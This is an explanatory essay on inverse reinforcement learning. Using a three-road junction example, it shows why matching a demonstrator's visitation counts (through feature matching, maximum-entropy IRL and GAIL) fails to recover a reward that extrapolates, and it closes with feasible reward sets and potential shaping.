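# Why matching a demonstrator's visitation counts does not recover a reward that extrapolates beyond the demonstrations

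## Visitation counts, rewards and three meanings of extrapolation

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down the reward, a number for each possible action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Writing the reward down is often the hard part, while records of behaviour may be plentiful. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) mentions labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers, health researchers who have physicians' treatment decisions, and engineers who have logs of expert pilots and drivers. Such records don't include the goals behind the behaviour.

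Many IRL methods search for a reward under which a learner reaches the same situations and takes the same actions there as often as the demonstrator (the person or policy being observed). Those frequencies are the demonstrator's visitation counts, and any objective that a learner satisfies best by reproducing them is a form of visitation matching. To judge the claim that visitation matching does not recover a reward that extrapolates beyond the demonstrations, we need to define the counts exactly and decide what "beyond the demonstrations" means, since researchers use the phrase for at least three different things.

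### A junction with three roads

The standard model of the setting is a Markov decision process. Its states are the situations an agent can be in, and its actions are what the agent can do there. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A reward function r gives a number r(u, a) for taking action a in state u. A policy π gives the probability π(a | u) of each action in each state. A discount γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects.

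One small example will serve throughout. An agent starts at a junction s, where there is no reward. Road L leads to a place x, road R to y, and road N to z. The true rewards at x, y and z are 1, 2 and 3. The agent collects the reward at the place it reaches once, and the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9. "True reward" means the reward function that the demonstrator is trying to maximise, however well it does so. This demonstrator does it badly, taking L with probability 0.8, R with probability 0.2, and never N. It may be a driver who chooses roads out of habit and doesn't know there is a reward at z.

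A demonstrator is perfect if its policy is optimal under the true reward and imperfect otherwise. Imperfect demonstrators are common. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of robot operators of uneven skill and the human raters who supply training data for language models.

Between perfection and arbitrary error lies a model of behaviour that much of the IRL literature relies on, the soft-optimal policy. It maximises the return plus a bonus for randomness. At each step the agent receives, besides the reward, λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, where entropy is −Σₐ π(a | u) log π(a | u), a quantity that is largest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one action is certain. The weight λ is the temperature. For a single choice among actions with values v(a), the agent picks probabilities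 q(a) to maximise

Σₐ q(a) v(a) − λ Σₐ q(a) log q(a).

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives q(a) proportional to exp(v(a)/λ). Worse actions still occur, but less often, and the temperature λ determines how much less. When the choice is one in a sequence, v(a) also includes discounted future rewards and entropy bonuses.

At the junction the three roads are worth 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7, each reward arriving one step late. A soft-optimal agent at temperature 1 would therefore take L with probability 0.105, R with 0.259 and N with 0.636. At temperature 0.3 the share of N rises to about 0.95, and at zero the policy becomes an ordinary optimal one that always takes N. At very high temperatures all three roads approach one third. (Terminology varies. In Skalse and Abate (2024), *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,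 the parameter called temperature is the inverse of this one, so a high value there means less randomness.)

Skalse and Abate defend the assumption that people choose this way by arguing that people with limited powers of reasoning tend to avoid plans that a single slip would ruin. For example, they might prefer a direct train to a slightly faster journey with tight connections. Economists reached the same formula in a different way. Kang shows that an agent that always picks the best option, but whose tastes shift by a private random amount at every decision, produces the same choice probabilities if the shifts follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel. An observer who sees only states and actions cannot tell the two accounts apart.

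### Counting visits

The visitation count of a state u and action a, also called the occupancy measure, is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes a in u:

ρ(u, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in u and takes a at step t), for t = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

At the junction, the agent is at s once, at step 0, so the counts of s with L, R and N are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. At step 1 it is at x with probability 0.8 and at y with probability 0.2. Multiplying by the discount factor of 0.9 gives counts of 0.72 for x and 0.18 for y. The count of z is 0.

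| Place | True reward | Probability of arriving | Visitation count | Contribution to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, by road L | 1 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| y, by road R | 2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| z, by road N | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column sums to 1.08, the demonstrator's return. The best possible return is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, from always taking N. The demonstrator's suboptimality, or how far its return falls below the best achievable under a given reward, is therefore 1.62.

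Multiplying counts by rewards and adding up works in general. The return is a sum over time: what the agent gets at step 0, at step 1, and onwards. Regroup the same sum by state and action, and every pair contributes its reward times the discounted number of visits to it, so that

return = Σ ρ(u, a) · r(u, a),

with the sum running over all pairs. In the language of vectors this is an inner product. Skalse and Abate describe it as a decomposition into two steps: the first, from policy to counts, involves the dynamics and does not involve the reward at all, while the second, from counts to return, is linear in the reward. For IRL this has a blunt consequence. Everything about a policy that matters to its return, under any reward whatever on those pairs, is already in its counts.

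Some papers scale the counts differently. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) multiplies them by 1 − γ so that they sum to one and form a probability distribution, while *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) leaves the factor out. Leaving it out makes the junction's arithmetic easier to read, and no argument depends on the choice.

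Not every list of non-negative numbers is a list of visitation counts. An agent can be in a state only because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere, and for each state u this gives an equation:

Σₐ ρ(u, a) = p₀(u) + γ · Σ ρ(u′, a′) · P(u | u′, a′).

Here p₀(u) is the probability of starting in u, P(u | u′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state u′ leads to u, and the second sum runs over all pairs u′, a′. Zhu and colleagues interpret these equations, called the flow constraints, as a conservation law in which probability enters at the start and the dynamics carry it onward. For x the equation is 0.72 = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8. No policy could have a count of 0.72 at both x and y, because the discounted flow out of the junction is only 0.9.

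The flow constraints turn out to be the only restriction. Syed and colleagues proved that any non-negative numbers satisfying them are the counts of some policy, and the proof is short enough to sketch. Fix a policy, and require the count of each pair to equal the policy's probability for that action times the flow into the state. That is a system of linear equations with as many unknowns as there are pairs. Because γ is below 1, each diagonal entry of the system's matrix outweighs the rest of its column, which makes the matrix invertible, so the system has exactly one solution: the counts of that policy. Going the other way, start from numbers that satisfy the flow constraints and define a policy by taking shares,

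π(a | u) = ρ(u, a) / Σ_b ρ(u, b), where b runs over the actions available in u.

The numbers solve this policy's own system, and by uniqueness they must be its counts.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, state the result as a one-to-one correspondence between counts and policies. Zhu and colleagues add a small qualification, that the shares exist only where the state has a positive count. At s, the division gives back 0.8, 0.2 and 0. At z, it would be zero divided by zero, so if z had two exits, any behaviour there would be compatible with the demonstrator's counts. The counts therefore determine a policy's behaviour only in the states it visits.

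We also can't tell from the counts whether the demonstrations came from one driver or several. If four drivers in five always take L and the fifth always takes R, their average counts are again 0.72, 0.18 and 0. Syed and colleagues showed that for any random mixture of policies, where the agent picks one at random at the start and keeps to it, there is a single policy with the same counts, and hence the same return under every reward.

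The counts at x, y and z can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space. The policies available at the junction fill a triangle with corners (0.9, 0, 0), (0, 0.9, 0) and (0, 0, 0.9), where each corner corresponds to always taking one of the roads. The demonstrator is at (0.72, 0.18, 0), on the edge between the first two corners. A reward is a direction in the same space, and the best policy under it is the point of the triangle furthest in that direction. An IRL method is given the point and must find a direction, which is the reverse of reinforcement learning.

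### Copying actions and inferring rewards

A learner that only has to act like the demonstrator does not need to infer a reward. Behaviour cloning, the most direct approach, fits a policy that predicts the action from the state, using every demonstrated state and action as a training example. Its known weakness is drift, which Zhu and colleagues describe as small mistakes carrying the learner into states that are rare or missing in the data, where it predicts poorly and its errors build up.

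IRL first infers a reward and then optimises a policy for it. Ho and Ermon note that compounding errors are less of a problem for IRL because this reward scores whole trajectories. But they also ask why an imitator needs to learn a reward, given that researchers often judge IRL algorithms by the behaviour they produce. Their own method learns the policy directly, by matching the demonstrator's visitation counts.

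Because visitation counts correspond to policies, a learner that matches the demonstrator's counts exactly also matches its action probabilities in every state the demonstrator visits. Within the original environment, the learned reward (the one the algorithm returns) then adds nothing to the imitation. The reward is useful for what a copied policy cannot provide. Skalse and Abate say that inferring the demonstrator's real preferences is not fundamentally important for imitation but is the whole point when the aim is to understand what an agent wants.

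The claim is therefore about the reward, and it holds even if the matching succeeds and the demonstrator's counts are known exactly, as if from unlimited demonstrations. More data of the same kind would not help. The reason for the failure depends on the demonstrator. Many rewards fit a perfect demonstrator's counts, so the counts alone do not identify the true one. If the demonstrator is imperfect, the true reward may not fit the counts at all. These two problems need different remedies, though discussions of IRL often treat them as one.

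### What "beyond the demonstrations" can mean

The most common meaning concerns performance. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, define a policy as extrapolating beyond the demonstrator if its return under the true reward exceeds the average return of the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) are concerned with this kind of extrapolation when they argue, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, that IRL ties a learner to the demonstrator's level. A stricter version requires a higher return than the best single demonstration. At the junction, always taking R meets the first definition but not the stricter one, because it earns 1.8, which is above the demonstrator's average of 1.08 but equal to what the demonstrator earned on each trip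 to y. Beating the best demonstration requires taking N at least some of the time.

A second meaning concerns coverage, or whether the learned reward gives sensible values to states and actions absent from the demonstrations. At the junction, this means whether the method gives z a sensible value. Ho and Ermon observe that in large environments a finite set of demonstrations leaves most of the estimated counts at exactly zero, so most states and actions are in the same position as z. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that rewards from the leading methods of the time, which assume soft-optimal behaviour, overfit the demonstrations and did poorly at assigning meaningful values to states outside them. The difficulty remains with newer algorithms. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts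 from the premise that equally well-fitting rewards generalise differently.

Lazzati and Metelli's paper is mainly about a third meaning of extrapolation, transfer to changed dynamics. Transfer means optimising a learned reward under dynamics different from those it was learned in, such as learning it in a simulator and then acting in the real world. They also allow the starting state and the discount to change, and add limits on cost that the demonstrator did not face. Success is then measured by how suboptimal the resulting policy is in the new environment under the true reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this separately from ordinary imitation, arguing that a policy is less portable than a reward.

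To see why, suppose a landslide cuts both L and N at the junction, so that each now leads straight to the end of the episode with no reward. A copy of the demonstrator's policy still takes L four times in five and earns 0.9 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.36. An agent that plans with the true reward switches to R and earns 1.8.

A reward can pass one of these tests and fail another. Optimising a learned reward of 1 at y and 0 everywhere else leads to R every time, which beats the demonstrator's return, but that reward is badly wrong about z. Another learned reward might assign 0 to the three places and 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7 to choosing L, R and N at the junction. In the original environment, it gives every policy the same return as the true reward does, including policies that take the unvisited road. After the landslide, an agent optimising it still takes N and gets no true reward.

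## How matching visitation counts produces a reward

The earliest visitation-matching methods matched a few weighted sums of counts rather than every count, which took less computation and was good enough for imitation. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that an engineer can list features φ(u), which are numbers that describe a state u, and that the true reward is a weighted sum w · φ(u) with unknown weights w. In highway driving, their motivating example, the features might indicate whether the car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane.

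### Matching features instead of counts

A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects,

μ(π) = Σ ρ(u, a) φ(u),

so each is a weighted sum of visitation counts, and the policy's return is w · μ(π). Suppose a learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ_E. Then for every weight vector of length at most 1,

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

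The learner earns almost exactly what the demonstrator earns, whatever the true reward weights are. This holds even if the demonstrator is imperfect and no one finds the weights.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses rewards along the way. It keeps a list of policies and repeatedly finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy on the list by the widest margin, then adds the optimal policy for those weights to the list. It stops when no weights give a margin above ε. A random mixture of the listed policies then comes within ε of the demonstrator's feature expectations.

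The junction example has one feature for each place, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere, so the demonstrator's feature expectations are its counts at x, y and z: 0.72, 0.18 and 0. The algorithm's list starts with the policy that always takes N. The weights that give the demonstrator the widest margin over this policy are proportional to (0.72, 0.18, −0.9), and the best policy under them always takes L. With that policy added to the list, the widest margin over both comes from weights proportional to (−1, 2, −1), and the best policy under them always takes R. Once that policy is added too, no weights put the demonstrator ahead of all three, and the algorithm returns the four-to-one mixture of "always L" and "always R", which has the demonstrator's counts.

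The two rewards the algorithm used along the way rank x and y differently, and neither ranks z first, although z has the highest true reward. The guarantee still holds, because the mixture's return is 1.08, exactly the same as the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng stated that their guarantee depends on matching the feature expectations and that the algorithm need not recover the true reward.

The number of demonstrations that suffices for the guarantee also grows with the number of features, not the number of states. In their 2004 grid experiments, 64 features covered 16,384 cells. However, the true reward has to be close to some weighted sum of the features, and the learner's possible loss grows with the gap between the two. With one feature for every state and action, the gap disappears and feature matching becomes full visitation matching.

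### Choosing one policy by entropy

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) pointed out that feature matching does not determine a unique reward or a unique policy. Many rewards make a given policy optimal, including the reward that is zero everywhere, and many policies have the same feature expectations. For example, suppose the only feature at the junction is the true reward itself, with values 1, 2 and 3. The demonstrator's feature expectation is 1.08. A driver who takes L nine times in ten and N once in ten has the same feature expectation, 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) = 1.08.

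Their remedy was to pick, among all distributions over paths that match the demonstrated features, the one with the greatest entropy. This distribution expresses no preference beyond what the matching requires. When the dynamics are deterministic, it has the form

P(path) ∝ exp(θ · f(path)),

where f(path) is the total of each feature along the path and θ is a list of weights, which the method returns as its reward. To fit θ, the algorithm climbs the likelihood of the demonstrated paths. The slope of the likelihood is the demonstrated feature totals minus the learner's expected totals, so the climb ends when the two agree. At that point, the paper notes, the learner performs as well as the demonstrator regardless of which weights the demonstrator is trying to optimise.

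For the one-feature junction, the matching probabilities are about 0.826 for L, 0.147 for R and 0.026 for N, and the fitted weight is about −1.9. The only feature is the true reward, so a negative weight implies that the driver dislikes the true reward. The weight must be negative because choosing roads uniformly at random would earn 1.8, the demonstrator earns 1.08, and only a negative weight lowers a random chooser's earnings below 1.8.

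The method predicted real drivers' routes well. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 path features such as road type and turns. On trips not used in the fitting, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. This only tests prediction for the same group of drivers, and a reward can predict their routes well without being what they wanted. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) lists simulated robots and some Atari games among the larger problems that later methods can handle.

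The 2008 formula goes wrong when the dynamics are random, because the entropy of whole paths includes randomness from the environment as well as from the agent's choices. Gleave and Toyer give an example with a safe route to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The path formula treats the lucky outcome as one the agent can choose for a small penalty of log 2, so it can predict that the agent takes the shortcut.

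Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the error by counting only the entropy of the actions, given what the agent knows when it acts. Maximising this causal entropy while matching features leads to a soft-optimal policy:

Q(u, a) = θ · φ(u, a) + γ Σ P(u′ | u, a) V(u′), with the sum over next states u′,

V(u) = log Σₐ exp Q(u, a),

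π(a | u) = exp(Q(u, a) − V(u)).

These are the ordinary planning equations, except that log-sum-exp, a softened maximum with temperature 1 here, replaces the maximum over actions. Learning alternates between solving these equations for the current weights and moving the weights by the demonstrator's feature expectations minus the learner's.

### The learned reward as a set of multipliers

Ho and Ermon dropped the features and allowed any reward on states and actions. They showed that running maximum causal entropy IRL and then optimising the reward it returns produces the policy with the demonstrator's counts. Their proof also shows what that reward is. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, but the version below uses rewards.

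Begin with a problem about counts that does not mention rewards. Write the entropy of a policy as a function of its visitation counts,

H(ρ) = −Σ ρ(u, a) log [ρ(u, a) / Σ_b ρ(u, b)],

where the fraction is the policy's probability of taking a in u. The problem is to maximise H(ρ) over all counts that satisfy the flow constraints, subject to

ρ(u, a) = ρ_E(u, a) for every state u and action a,

with ρ_E standing for the demonstrator's counts. It's an odd problem, since the equalities leave a single candidate and we already know the solution. The interest lies in the method for solving it.

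The standard method for equality constraints is to attach a number, a Lagrange multiplier, to each one. Call the multiplier for u and a r(u, a). The Lagrangian is

L(ρ, r) = H(ρ) + Σ r(u, a) [ρ(u, a) − ρ_E(u, a)].

Now regroup the terms:

L(ρ, r) = { Σ r(u, a) ρ(u, a) + H(ρ) } − Σ r(u, a) ρ_E(u, a).

The multipliers r act as a reward function. Under this reward, the part in braces is a return plus an entropy bonus, which is what a soft-optimal agent maximises, and the last term is the demonstrator's return.

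For each r, let g(r) be the maximum of L(ρ, r) over the valid counts. This is the amount by which the highest attainable sum of return and entropy exceeds the demonstrator's return when the reward is r. The dual problem is to find the r that minimizes g(r). Maximum causal entropy IRL has the same objective, so the reward it learns is the set of multipliers that solves the dual.

It remains to show that optimising this reward gives back the demonstrator's counts. Setting ρ = ρ_E makes the bracket in the Lagrangian vanish, so L(ρ_E, r) = H(ρ_E) for every r, and therefore g(r) ≥ H(ρ_E). The theory of convex optimisation supplies the other half: the smallest value of g is equal to H(ρ_E). Let r̂ be a reward that attains it. Then

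L(ρ_E, r̂) = H(ρ_E) = g(r̂),

which means that the demonstrator's counts maximise L(ρ, r̂).

Only the counts ρ_E maximize the Lagrangian. H is strictly concave, so the entropy halfway between two different lists of counts is higher than the average of their two entropies. The rest of the Lagrangian is linear in ρ, so if two lists tied for the maximum, the list halfway between them would give a higher value than either, which is impossible. Every soft-optimal policy for r̂ therefore has the counts ρ_E.

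A finite r̂ may not exist if the demonstrator never takes one of the available actions, because a soft-optimal policy gives every action a positive probability. Ziebart and colleagues avoided this in 2010 by assuming that the demonstrator's choices have full support. The driver at the junction never takes N, so g keeps decreasing towards its limit as the reward at z goes to minus infinity.

The theorem also concerns an agent that optimises r̂ with the entropy bonus. Without the bonus, the agent can do better or worse than the demonstrator. In a 2010 experiment, Ziebart and colleagues fitted a quadratic cost to five simulated helicopter flights, which they made by adding noise to an optimal hovering controller. The optimal controller for the learned cost did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. The noise was random error around the right behaviour, and dropping the entropy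 bonus removed it. At the junction, dropping the bonus makes the agent always take L, the driver's habitual choice, which earns 0.9, less than the demonstrator's 1.08.

### What the multipliers measure

Dual ascent can start with every multiplier at zero, which makes the reward zero everywhere. The soft-optimal learner then takes each road a third of the time and has a count of 0.3 at each place. Each step adds to each place's reward the demonstrator's count minus the learner's, multiplied by a step size. With a step size of 1, the rewards after one step are 0.42 at x, −0.12 at y and −0.30 at z. This order is the reverse of the true one, since the true rewards are 1, 2 and 3. The true rewards affect the calculation only through the driver's behaviour.

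If the process goes on, it settles the gap between x and y. A soft-optimal agent chooses L four times as often as R when 0.9 r(x) − 0.9 r(y) = log 4, so r(x) has to exceed r(y) by 1.54. (This puts all the reward at the places; other solutions of the dual spread it differently.)

In optimisation, a multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable objective changes as a constraint moves. The objective here is the entropy of the driver's choices, which would fall at a rate of 1.54 per visit if we required slightly more visits to x and correspondingly fewer to y. Without a reward, a learner would spread its visits evenly over the roads. The learned reward makes the learner match the demonstrator's proportions, and it is the same whether the driver prefers x, does not know about z, or turns left out of habit.

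The multipliers can reveal the demonstrator's preferences if the demonstrator chooses in the way the entropy term assumes. Suppose the driver were soft-optimal at temperature 1, taking R with probability 0.259 and N with probability 0.636. The same calculation for z and y would then give log(0.636 / 0.259) / 0.9 = 1, which is the true difference between their rewards. But the analyst supplies the assumption about how the driver chooses, and matching the counts doesn't test it, because the method matches them equally well whether or not the driver is soft-optimal.

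### From one penalty to a family of methods

Exact matching is a poor aim when data are limited, since it forbids the learner anything missing from the sample. Ho and Ermon therefore added a convex penalty ψ(r), a regulariser, to the dual problem, so that IRL minimises ψ(r) + g(r). This is a minimum over rewards of a maximum over counts. Because the expression is convex in the reward and concave in the counts, the two operations can trade places. The resulting policy maximises

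H(ρ) − d(ρ, ρ_E), where d(ρ, ρ_E) = max over r of { Σ r(u, a) [ρ_E(u, a) − ρ(u, a)] − ψ(r) }.

The distance d is the largest value, over all rewards, of the demonstrator's return minus the learner's return minus the penalty on that reward. The choice of penalty therefore determines how the distance between counts is measured.

| Penalty on the reward | Distance between counts | Method |
|---|---|---|
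| None | Zero if the counts are equal, infinite otherwise | Maximum causal entropy IRL with unrestricted rewards |
| Infinite unless r = w · φ with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 | Straight-line distance between feature expectations | Abbeel and Ng, with an entropy bonus |
| Infinite unless r is a weighted average of the features | The learner's largest shortfall on a single feature | Syed and colleagues, with an entropy bonus |
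| An average over the demonstrator's states and actions (below) | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Generative adversarial imitation learning |

Unlike the other methods here, Syed and colleagues' method is not strictly visitation matching. A shortfall can be negative, so a learner that beats the demonstrator on every feature scores better than one that matches it. The method requires the engineer to know in advance that more of each feature is never bad.

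### Why GAIL's discriminator ends at 0.5

The last line of the table is Ho and Ermon's own method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Its penalty allows only positive rewards and is equal to

ψ(r) = Σ ρ_E(u, a) [r(u, a) − log(1 − exp(−r(u, a)))].

Put this into the formula for d and write D(u, a) = exp(−r(u, a)), a number between 0 and 1. The terms with ρ_E · r cancel, leaving

d(ρ, ρ_E) = max over D of Σ { ρ(u, a) log D(u, a) + ρ_E(u, a) log(1 − D(u, a)) }.

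This is the score of a classifier that distinguishes the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, where D is its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the learner. (Most later papers reverse the labels.) Generative adversarial networks use the same set-up to produce images, with a generator that makes samples and a classifier, called the discriminator, that tries to distinguish them from real data. At the best D, the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of visitation counts, up to a constant, and it is smallest when the counts agree.

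GAIL alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the policy, with −log D as the policy's reward. GAIL imitated well in Ho and Ermon's 2016 tests on nine simulated control tasks. It almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, and it matched the demonstrator on the hardest task, a running humanoid with 376 observed quantities.

But what happens to the reward? For fixed counts, each D(u, a) maximises ρ log D + ρ_E log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives

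D(u, a) = ρ(u, a) / [ρ(u, a) + ρ_E(u, a)].

The reward therefore depends on the learner as much as on the demonstrator. At the junction it develops like this:

| The learner's choice of L, R, N | Reward at x | Reward at y | Reward at z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.22 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.64 | 1.10 | Undetermined |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 (the demonstrator's) | 0.69 | 0.69 | Undetermined |

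The reward is higher at x while the learner goes there too seldom, and higher at y while it goes to x too often. Once the counts match, D is 0.5 wherever the demonstrator goes, and the reward is log 2 = 0.69 at both places. A new agent trained from scratch on this final reward would have no reason to prefer L to R. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, 2021) likewise states that a discriminator trained to optimality returns 0.5 for both learner and demonstrator. Where neither of them goes, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

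This is strictly true only when the policy gets no entropy bonus, and Ho and Ermon used none in all but one task. With a bonus, the learner stays slightly more random than the demonstrator, and D differs from 0.5 just enough to maintain that extra randomness. In both cases, the reward was used to train the policy. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) observes that Ho and Ermon did not analyse the learned reward.

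Stopping adversarial training early doesn't solve the problem, because an unfinished discriminator reflects the learner's current mistakes. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) illustrated this with an agent that had to follow demonstrations through an L-shaped maze, where the adversarial reward changed with the learner's policy throughout training. They replaced that reward with a function fitted to the demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins, and got results comparable to those of an adversarial method on simulated humanoid motions. Such a reward stays fixed and can be reused, but it still measures closeness to the demonstrated motions.

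Good behaviour from a GAIL agent is also weak evidence that the discriminator has learned the task, because the formula that turns D into a reward can account for part of that behaviour. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 to a goal, where the episode ends. Because the reward −log D is always positive, a learner that steps back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing collects reward for longer. With the optimal discriminator against that learner and a discount of 0.99, the detour returns 2.44 and the direct route 1.78.

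An always-negative reward instead encourages the agent to end the episode quickly. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) fixed D at 0.5 from the start, so the reward was a constant penalty per step with no information from the demonstrations. Agents still learned the simpler grid tasks, in which reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode.

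### A discriminator that leaves a reward behind

Maximum-entropy IRL does return a reward, and a small change to the discriminator shows where the difference lies. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) proves that a sample-based form of maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to a generative adversarial network whose discriminator receives the generator's own probability as an input. For single actions, and with D now the probability that the demonstrator produced the action, the discriminator is

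D(u, a) = exp f(u, a) / [exp f(u, a) + π(a | u)],

where π is the learner's policy and training adjusts only f. At convergence D is again 0.5 everywhere, but now this requires exp f(u, a) = π(a | u). The output is uninformative while f is not. Adversarial IRL, a method designed for reusing rewards in changed environments, builds on this form.

The learner has by then copied the demonstrator, so by the same equation f(u, a) is the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of taking a in u. Gleave and Toyer show that if the demonstrator is soft-optimal, this equals the action's soft advantage, Q(u, a) − V(u), under the true reward. For the driver at the junction, f is log 0.8 = −0.22 for L and log 0.2 = −1.61 for R, and it falls without limit for N. An agent that optimises f with the entropy bonus will drive just as the demonstrator did, because f encodes the demonstrator's policy.

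## Why a perfect demonstrator still leaves the reward undetermined

Visitation counts don't determine the reward even when the demonstrator is perfect. Suppose a new driver at the junction knows all three places and always takes N, and we have watched enough trips to know that the driver's visitation counts are exactly 0.9 at z and 0 at x and y. No policy earns more than this driver's 2.7, so the driver is perfect. But many different rewards would make always taking N the best policy, so we can't identify the true reward from the counts.

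### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal. A policy's return is the sum of its counts times the rewards, so a reward r belongs to the set if

Σ r(u, a) [ρ_E(u, a) − ρ(u, a)] ≥ 0 for all achievable counts ρ,

where ρ_E again stands for the demonstrator's counts. Every ρ gives one linear inequality. At the junction two of them are enough, because any policy's return is an average of what the three roads earn. If all the reward is at the places, as it really is, the two inequalities are r(z) ≥ r(x) and r(z) ≥ r(y). Nothing compares x with y. If we drew the three rewards independently from one continuous distribution, a third of the draws would satisfy both inequalities, and half of those would put x above y.

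The perfect driver's counts are at the corner (0, 0, 0.9) of the triangle of achievable counts. A reward is a direction, and the feasible rewards are the directions in which no point of the triangle lies further out than that corner. This set is the normal cone at the corner. It is a cone because adding two feasible rewards, or multiplying one by a positive number such as 2 or 1/100, gives another feasible reward.

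The freedom to rescale a reward matters little. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) proved that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. They treat both changes as a choice of units, so rewards of 1, 2 and 3 are equivalent to rewards of 0, ½ and 1. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by allowing only non-negative rewards that sum to one over all states and actions.

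That still leaves the constant reward in the set. Adding up the flow constraints over all states shows that every policy's counts have the same total, 1/(1 − γ), so a reward of c everywhere gives every policy the same return and makes all of them optimal. (This assumes that the process never ends. It also works at the junction, where every trip has two steps and the counts total 1.9. If some policies can finish sooner than others, a constant reward does favour some of them.)

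Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the whole feasible set for rewards that depend only on the state. Write P_π for the matrix of next-state probabilities under the demonstrator's policy and P_a for the same matrix when the agent takes action a. The policy is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a.

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r gives the expected discounted reward from each state onwards under the demonstrator's policy. For that policy to be optimal, the demonstrator's action in every state must lead to a next state worth at least as much, on average, as the next state under any other action. If r is zero everywhere, this condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. The zero reward is the best-known degenerate solution because it fits any behaviour and so does not explain the demonstrator's choices.

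More observation doesn't remove the ambiguity, because, as Amin and Singh point out, the zero reward remains consistent with optimal behaviour after any number of experiments, even in different environments. They add that an indifferent agent may behave exactly like one with goals, so an algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifferent agents would have to misjudge some agents that do have goals.

Other degenerate solutions look more informative. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention rewards that are positive for the demonstrator's own action in each state and zero for any other. If the positive value is the same in every state, the demonstrator receives the maximum reward at every step, so this reward always fits, but maximizing it only requires copying the demonstrator.

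Ng and Russell proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives as widely as possible. At the junction, if rewards must lie between 0 and 3, the gap between N and the second-best road is widest when the reward is 3 at z and 0 at both x and y. This rule excludes the zero reward, but it also makes x and y equally good, which is false and unsupported by the driver's behaviour.

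### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward go well beyond its units and still have no effect on any comparison between policies. Give each state u an arbitrary number Φ(u), its potential, and define a new reward

r′(u, a) = r(u, a) + Φ(u) − γ Σ P(u′ | u, a) Φ(u′), with the sum over next states u′.

Each step adds the potential of the current state to the agent's reward and subtracts the discounted potential of the next state. The following step adds back what was subtracted, so over a whole path these terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which no policy can influence.

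The flow constraints turn this into a proof. For each state u, they equate the visits to u with the starts there, p₀(u), plus the discounted arrivals. Multiply the constraint for each u by Φ(u) and add up over all states. Moving the arrivals to the left and collecting what belongs to each state and action gives

Σ ρ(u, a) [Φ(u) − γ Σ P(u′ | u, a) Φ(u′)] = Σ p₀(u) Φ(u).

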